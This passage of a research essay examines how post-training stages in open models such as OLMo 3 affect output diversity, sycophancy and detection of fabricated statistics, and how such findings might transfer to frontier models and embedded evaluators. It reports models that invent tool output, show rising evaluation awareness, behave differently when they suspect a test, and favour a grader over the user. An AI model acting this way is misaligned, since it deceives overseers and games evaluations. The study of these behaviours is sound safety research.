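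No general rule emerged, which is unsurprising with only three habits and one model lineage. The team suggests looking for an explanation in the preference pairs. Nobody controlled for brevity in Malay when building these data, so the chosen responses could be shorter or longer than the rejected ones. The pairs are public, so anyone can compare their lengths. Given the HH-Harmless result, though, that comparison may still mislead when both responses differ from the model's own.

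It is stranger that the model still invented tool output after RLVR on mathematics, since doing so often leads to wrong answers. One possible reason is that RLVR also rewards responses that contain invented output whenever the final answer is right.

### Where output diversity is lost

Post-training also makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured this in 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints at 7B for *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled $K = 16$ answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to fiction, and removed any reasoning text. A separate model turned each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning. Diversity is one minus the average cosine between pairs:

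$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Sixteen answers with the same meaning score close to zero. As a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks, the checkpoints kept:

| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | 93% |

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning alone needn't reduce diversity much. The models in the other two rows go through the same three stages with different data, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine where diversity falls. Two teacher models wrote the Think SFT responses, while the Instruct SFT data come from more sources.

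The evidence that the training data caused the collapse is stronger than it looks in the table, because Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT model. Training on the Instruct data therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62%. Since one SFT run cut diversity and the next restored some of it, SFT as a method can't be the cause of the collapse. But the two runs also started from different models, and a model that has already collapsed may regain some variety from any new data. Running Instruct SFT directly from the base model would settle this.

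Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's smaller effect on the Think model mainly to its starting point, since the model had little diversity left to lose. This explains only part of the gap, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining diversity, about a tenth in Think compared with more than a third in Instruct. The preference data also differ, since only the Instruct branch adds GPT-judged and multi-turn pairs.

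Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer different mistakes, which isn't a loss. To check for this, the team remeasured diversity among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the reduction remained, so the models had mostly lost variety in their mistakes. On mathematics, 57–64% of the reduction remained, and on instruction following, 83% did.

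The remaining variety is useful for majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. On a set of algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and the Think model without its reasoning text were both right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the Think model.

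In the Think branch, diversity fell by 78% on questions about contested opinions, one of the branch's steepest drops. A classifier still found that the Think model's answers to these questions contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The diversity measure captures similar phrasing and subject matter better than similar opinions, so it can't show which viewpoints disappeared.

These results are compatible with the rise in the effective number of directions in Tülu 3.1's activations during SFT, because a model can separate prompts more finely while still answering each one in only one way. RankMe measures that number across different texts, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared answers to one prompt.

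### Diversity with the reasoning suppressed

The Think and Instruct models differ in format as well as data, and long reasoning might itself lead every sample to the same answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each of the Think models' responses with an empty reasoning block, so that the models answered immediately. This changed the format but not the weights, so diversity should have recovered if the format had caused the collapse.

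The paper reports no recovery on any task at any stage. Its own appendix disagrees for summarization:

| Task | Base | Final Think | Final Think, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
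| Contested opinions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| Fiction (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |

Without reasoning, the model regained about 84% of the lost diversity when summarizing Reddit posts and 69% when summarizing news articles. It regained almost none on mathematics and contested opinions, which supports the claim that the collapse on those tasks is in the weights. The summaries also became much worse, with the score on news articles falling by 48%, so some of the regained diversity may come from poor summaries that go wrong in different ways. Measuring diversity among only the good summaries, as the team did for tasks with checkable answers, would show how much diversity remains without them.

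### Fabricated statistics

Some weaknesses stay almost the same through every stage. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice impossible statistics when they weigh conflicting sources. In each test, four sources in a workplace chat give estimates of some quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and the model has to settle on one number. One of the sources, an analyst, disagrees with the others. If the analyst's estimate is $a$, the average of the others is $c$ and the model's answer is $\hat y$, the analyst's influence is

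$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat y - c}{a - c}$$

With the others at 82%, the analyst at 49% and an answer of 55%, the influence is 27/33, or about 0.82.

The researchers varied how the analyst backed up the claim. In one version, the analyst described a sound method with valid statistics. In another, the method was the same but the statistics were impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03% from 2,400 customers, when the interval should be about 73.3–76.7%. In a third, the analyst used impressive jargon for a method that didn't suit the task.

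Sensitivity to a bad method is the influence lost when the jargon replaces a sound method. Sensitivity to fabricated statistics is the influence lost when impossible numbers replace valid ones. For the 32B Think lineage, averaged over three scenarios, these were:

| Stage | Bad method | Fabricated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 0.53 | 0.05 |
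| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Pradhan and Goley write that sensitivity to a bad method improves monotonically, but it dips at DPO. The confidence intervals for SFT and DPO barely touch, so the dip is probably real. After DPO, describing a sound method instead of giving a bare number also helped the analyst less (0.50, down from 0.61). The DPO model may simply have stayed closer to the majority.

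Sensitivity to fabricated statistics grew slightly during reinforcement learning, and the last two values are distinguishable from zero. But in OLMo 3.1 Think, the analyst still had more than 90% as much influence with impossible numbers as with valid ones.

Lack of ability explains part of the problem. When asked to review only the claim, OLMo 3.1 Think never identified the flaw in the marketing scenario, where finding it requires knowledge of a specialized statistical test. It identified the impossible interval 97% of the time and an implausible correlation in the public-health scenario 75% of the time. The model could therefore do the check in those two scenarios, but the check rarely affected its estimate.

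The model's activations show a similar gap. Probes trained to separate valid from impossible statistics in one scenario also worked in the others when the claim stood alone, with an average score of 0.88 (0.5 is chance). In the four-source chat, the score fell to 0.56, although a probe for sound and unsound methods still reached 0.92.

Pradhan and Goley think that models don't check statistics because the training data never give them a reason to. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, and the problems used in reinforcement learning require the model to reason from the numbers it is given. No retraining experiment has tested this explanation. Instructions alone don't fix the problem. Prompting OLMo 3.1 Think to verify every source's statistics reduced the analyst's influence by 0.19 when the numbers were impossible and by 0.16 when they were valid.

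## What open pipelines can say about undisclosed frontier recipes

The habits traced so far belong to models whose training data anyone can download. Most people use models from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep most of their post-training recipes secret. An effect found in OLMo 3 may also occur in these models, but only under certain conditions, which outsiders can partly check.

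### What developers disclose

Anthropic briefly summarizes the training of Claude Opus 4.7 on its Transparency Hub. The data included public and private datasets and "synthetic data generated by other models". After pretraining, the model underwent "substantial post-training" to align its behaviour with Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. In this summary, Anthropic doesn't name the other models or say whether Claude learned to imitate their responses or to prefer some of them over others. It also leaves out the loss function, the order of the stages and the amount of reinforcement learning.

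With each major model, developers publish a system card, a long report made up mostly of safety tests. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is 244 pages long, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). In its table of contents, the section on training data and process starts on the same page as the next section, so it takes up less than one page. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful changes in this part of the November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2.

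Anthropic sometimes rules out a cause, as in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, where it writes that any skill the model has in cybersecurity probably comes from general ability "rather than targeted training". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 has "Not applicable" under model dependencies. That entry seems to concern existing models that a developer has modified to make a new one, not models that wrote training text, so it probably doesn't rule out a teacher model.

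In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it counts signs of misaligned behaviour at successive steps of reinforcement learning and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as post-training stages and mentions both verifiable rewards and rewards from models, but gives no amounts.

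### Components with and without an open counterpart

The open recipes include training on teacher outputs, contrastive preference training and RLVR, but they mostly leave out four other components. In constitution or character training, a written description of the desired values or personality guides the writing and judging of training examples. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the model learns to reason about the text of a safety policy before it answers. A learned reward model is a network trained on preferences and then used to score responses during reinforcement learning. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model takes many steps with tools, such as editing and running code, before it receives a reward.

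| Component | Sign that frontier developers use it | Closest open counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Training on teacher outputs | Anthropic reports synthetic data from other models | SFT in OLMo 3, with named teachers |
| Contrastive preference training | Google's reward modelling implies preference data; the use of a DPO-like loss is unconfirmed | DPO in Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 |
| RLVR | Google names verifiable rewards | Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 |
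| Constitution or character training | Anthropic's constitution | Replications on small models |
| Reasoning over a written safety policy | OpenAI's deliberative alignment | None in the Ai2 releases |
| Learned reward model | Google's reward modelling stage | Public reward models; the judge for OLMo 3's chat prompts |
| Large-scale agentic reinforcement learning | Inferred from the agents that developers sell | A few open projects, from base models with undisclosed data |

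Newer open projects fill the gaps only partly. In 2025, Maiya and colleagues published a recipe for character training with code and data, but they applied it to small models that other companies had already post-trained. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3 the same year with its reinforcement learning code and environments, but the model started from a Z.ai base model whose pretraining data aren't public. Neither project offers a single lineage with public data from pretraining onward.

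### From one recipe to another

Suppose that a component $c$, such as DPO on pairs from a large and a small teacher, raises some measurement $m$ in OLMo 3. Let $m(R)$ be the value in the final model trained with recipe $R$, and $m(R - c)$ the value in a model trained with the same recipe minus that component. The component's effect is

$$\Delta_R(c) = m(R) - m(R - c)$$

The effect depends on the whole recipe, and an experiment on OLMo 3 measures it for one recipe only. To conclude that it also occurs in a particular frontier model, one needs four premises:

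1. The component has the effect in an open pipeline.
2. The frontier developer uses the component.
3. Nothing else in the developer's recipe cancels the effect.
4. The effect also occurs at a larger scale.

The conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. Say that the first has a probability of 95%, and that the others, each given the ones before it, have probabilities of 60%, 60% and 80%. All four then hold with a probability of $0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.27$. If the developer confirmed that it used the component, this would rise to 0.46. (These numbers are invented, and 27% isn't the probability that the model has the property, since the model might have acquired it in some other way.)

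The first premise has the best support where researchers have retrained a model, as they did for sycophantic agreement, detection of injected concepts, and Tülu 3's denials of true inventions, though many of those results come from single runs. The link between RLVR and evaluation awareness has weaker support because it comes from comparing released checkpoints, and nobody has yet changed the recipe to test it.

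### Whether the developer uses the same component

"Preference training" is too broad to serve as the component in the second premise. DPO raised sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 and lowered it in Tülu 3, so the name of the method doesn't predict even the direction of the effect. The component has to be as specific as "pairs in which a large model's response is preferred to a much smaller model's", and none of the disclosures above is that specific.

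The second premise is easier to defend for reinforcement learning, because OpenAI and Google both confirm they use it. But the resemblance may be superficial, since OLMo 3's training rewards single responses, whereas a frontier run may also include tasks that take an agent hours. We don't know which aspect of RLVR makes a model remark on being tested, so we can't say whether the two count as the same component.

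Research into causes can therefore help even if developers disclose nothing new, because it shows which facts about a recipe matter. Training OLMo 3 on the same pairs with several contrastive losses other than DPO also made it more sycophantic. For this effect, whether a frontier developer uses DPO therefore matters less than whether it contrasts responses from two models that differ in how readily they abandon an answer.

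### Whether later training cancels the effect

In open pipelines, later training stages sometimes preserve the effects of earlier ones and sometimes reverse them. In OLMo 2, the refusal direction present after SFT persisted through DPO and reinforcement learning, as did three accidental habits in Tülu 3. But OLMo 3's safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO, and Instruct SFT restored much of the output diversity that Think SFT had removed. A frontier recipe with more stages has more opportunities for such reversals.

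Frontier developers also try to cancel some effects of training. If OpenAI modifies a run when it counts more misaligned behaviour, the behaviours it knows how to count are less likely to reach the finished model. Suppose preference training raises a model's sycophancy rate from 10% to 30%, and a later stage brings it back to 10%. Preference training had a large effect when it was applied, but the released model is no more sycophantic than before. Findings from OLMo may therefore be a better guide to what happens during frontier training than to what users see.

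But measuring a problem doesn't guarantee a fix. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Changes that show only in activations are also likely to go uncorrected. In OLMo 2, for example, refusal grew more dependent on one direction, which the refusal rate alone would not have revealed.

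### Whether scale changes the effect

The OLMo and Tülu cases involve models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, but those models are probably far larger. Goodfire recently tested a method that uses signals inside a model to reward it for solving tasks in the intended way. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that the models in those tests were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make directions and probes more reliable, but this is still unproven.

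Comparisons between sizes in the OLMo family are mildly encouraging. In the MASK study, remarks about being tested became more common between DPO and the final Think model at both 7B and 32B. Penalizing the use of the sycophancy direction worked at 7B, 13B and 32B. But the effect of steering toward evaluation awareness grew from stage to stage only at 7B, not at 32B. The range of sizes is also narrow. On a logarithmic scale, 32B is only about a quarter of the way from 7B to a model 300 times that size.

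There are theoretical reasons to expect some effects in models of any size. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the derivation that links a student's behaviour to the ratio between its teachers, or in the argument about refusals that open with the same word. But the teacher formula greatly overestimated the rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy, so it seems safer to expect an effect in the same direction than one of the same size.

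Training length is another kind of scale. OLMo 3.1 Think's scores were still rising when its reinforcement learning ended. A frontier run could last much longer, and the effect might keep growing, level off or reverse.

### Developers' own comparisons across training

A developer can avoid this chain of inference by measuring its own checkpoints. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, published a joint study with OpenAI in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement learning run. This tenfold increase is much larger than the one the forum study found during OLMo 3's RLVR, though the prompts and measurements differ.

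The agreement in direction is the best evidence so far that a finding about training stages holds for both open and frontier models. OpenAI's run came first, and Ai2 released OLMo 3 two months after the study appeared, so the open model did not predict the frontier result. Anyone can now look for the cause using OLMo's public prompts, reward code and intermediate checkpoints.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions related work with OpenAI, in which models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. This fits the suggestion that OLMo 3 starts to reason about its grader because it has to guess which answers will be accepted. Repeating the measurement on OLMo 3's RLVR checkpoints would test that suggestion directly.

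It is less clear whether awareness of a test changes behaviour in the same way in different models. OLMo 3 Think refuses more often in responses that mention a test. But OpenAI found that models that do a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being evaluated, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so suspecting a test doesn't simply make models behave better. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test measures. A model might become more cautious when it suspects a safety test and less cautious when it suspects a test of ability.

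The frontier evidence on detecting injected concepts comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), for which Jack Lindsey devised the test. The study compared Claude models with "helpful-only" variants, which share the same pretrained base but were post-trained not to refuse. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time in the best setting, and no production model falsely claimed to detect a concept in 100 control trials. Some older production models were reluctant to take part, and their helpful-only variants did better.

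Because each pair of variants shares a base model, the difference within a pair must come from post-training. This broadly agrees with the OLMo retraining experiments, but it doesn't test the role of contrast, because the variants differ in how they learned to handle refusals. Removing the safety pairs hardly changed OLMo's score, but training related to refusals seems to have held back detection in older Claude models. The Claude result may therefore show an effect that is hard to see in OLMo, since a component can matter more in a recipe that relies on it more heavily.

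### Training snapshots and internal features in system cards

System cards from 2026 provide some data on training snapshots and some on internal features. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one, and had a model check the transcripts for refusals and deliberate underperformance (card passage quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). That check covered the models' behaviour, and Anthropic separately used sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of the same model.

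*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another method from that assessment. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The team has released its training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, so researchers could apply the method to OLMo's stage checkpoints.

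For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from behavioural audits, and a judge scored how strongly an internal recognition of the test influenced what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10:

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
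|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These numbers are more informative than counts of remarks because they come from inside the models. But they compare released models, which may differ in their base, their data and their amount of reinforcement learning, so the rise can't be attributed to any particular training stage. Running the same procedure on snapshots from a single training run would allow comparisons between stages of a frontier model, like those made with OLMo. cheema also objects that the card contains little about how, and how much, evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour.

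### Possibility, prediction and claims about a named model

An open experiment can prove that an effect is possible, which requires only the first premise. The sycophancy experiments showed that preference data can make a model give in more often even when the data contain almost no disputes over facts. A frontier developer therefore can't rule out this effect just by searching its preference data for sycophantic examples.

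The same experiments also support a prediction about developers who train on preference pairs in which the chosen response comes from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. After this stage, the developer's model should abandon correct answers more often when a user objects without naming an alternative. A developer knows whether it used such pairs and has the checkpoints from before and after the stage, so it could run the published test on both. If the rate didn't rise, the reason would have to be the model's size, its earlier training or some detail of the data, since later training couldn't affect a checkpoint saved straight after the stage.

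A claim about a named model is much harder to support. Showing that a particular Claude or GPT model is sycophantic because of its preference data requires all four premises and some evidence against other causes, such as rewards based on users' ratings. No finding from OLMo or Tülu currently meets that standard. Even for evaluation awareness, OpenAI's experimental run shows that reinforcement learning can raise the rate in a frontier developer's model, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning explains the rate in any commercial model.

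Anthropic knows its own recipe, but it too draws only moderate conclusions from it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "somewhat unlikely" that the specific training processes Anthropic used produced unknown pervasive misalignment, meaning unnoticed harmful goals that affect the model's behaviour everywhere. The report concludes overall that such misalignment in a severe form is "very unlikely", but this stronger claim is also based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, and Anthropic's alignment assessment.

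### Disclosures that would test the open findings

Developers needn't publish a whole recipe to test whether an open finding applies to their models. In most cases, a few measurements and one fact about the data would be enough:

| Finding in an open model | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|
| Pairs from a large and a small teacher raise sycophantic agreement | The agreement rate before and after preference training, and whether the pairs contrast models of different sizes |
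| Contrastive training produces detection of injected concepts | Detection and false positive rates for two models that differ only in whether they had contrastive training |
| RLVR raises evaluation awareness | The rate of remarks, and an internal score, at several snapshots of one run |
| Repeated openings concentrate refusal in one direction | The share of refusals in the SFT data that begin with the most common word |

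A developer could release most of this without naming a teacher model or giving its data mix. Doing so would also take little extra work where matched models already exist. Anthropic, for example, still makes helpful-only variants and used one with reduced safety training to test Claude Opus 5.5, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

### What embedded evaluators can see

Outside evaluators with access to a company's training runs could make such measurements themselves. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint come too late, because serious failures can arise during training or internal use.

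In 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 external testers snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training. The testers could see how the models behaved, but this kind of testing doesn't reveal which data or rewards shaped that behaviour.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, at least two of the four should see intermediate checkpoints. Apollo gets selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training. METR, which measures frontier models' abilities and risks, can sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read its rollouts. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to selected released and unreleased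 models.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see reasoning traces along with their rewards. This access to rollouts goes beyond what Ai2 has released, and Apollo could use it to check whether responses that mention a test earn higher rewards.

Sampling from a checkpoint yields only text, however, and testing the findings about directions and features requires activations. Goodfire is the evaluator whose announced work focuses on model internals. That work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. The announced scopes also concentrate on reinforcement learning and safety tests. They don't specifically include the checkpoints from just before and after a preference stage, which researchers would need to test the sycophancy and concept-detection findings.

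Goodfire's role does show another use for open pipelines. According to Ai2, before the agreement Goodfire used OLMo's post-training stack to predict changes in behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. Researchers can check a tracing method on OLMo by retraining the model, then try the method on a secret recipe, even if the two recipes produce different effects.

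OpenAI and Apollo disagree about how much the evaluators will see. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). An OpenAI employee replied that the part in question is the full training run of the company's next frontier model (Elbadil, *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق*, 2026). Checkpoints from a full run would let evaluators compare every stage in one lineage, while checkpoints from a single segment could only show changes within that segment.

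Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has said evaluators will be able to observe training. The details of access and reporting were still unsettled in October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, so it isn't known whether Faculty will be able to run its own tests on intermediate checkpoints.

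Publishing findings may be as difficult as getting access. Reuters found that the information developers want to protect as trade secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risks. The source of preference pairs is a likely example. At OpenAI, Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them, but OpenAI may remove confidential evidence. Readers might then learn that a behaviour increased during one stage but not what data the stage used, so they could not do the retraining needed to identify the cause.
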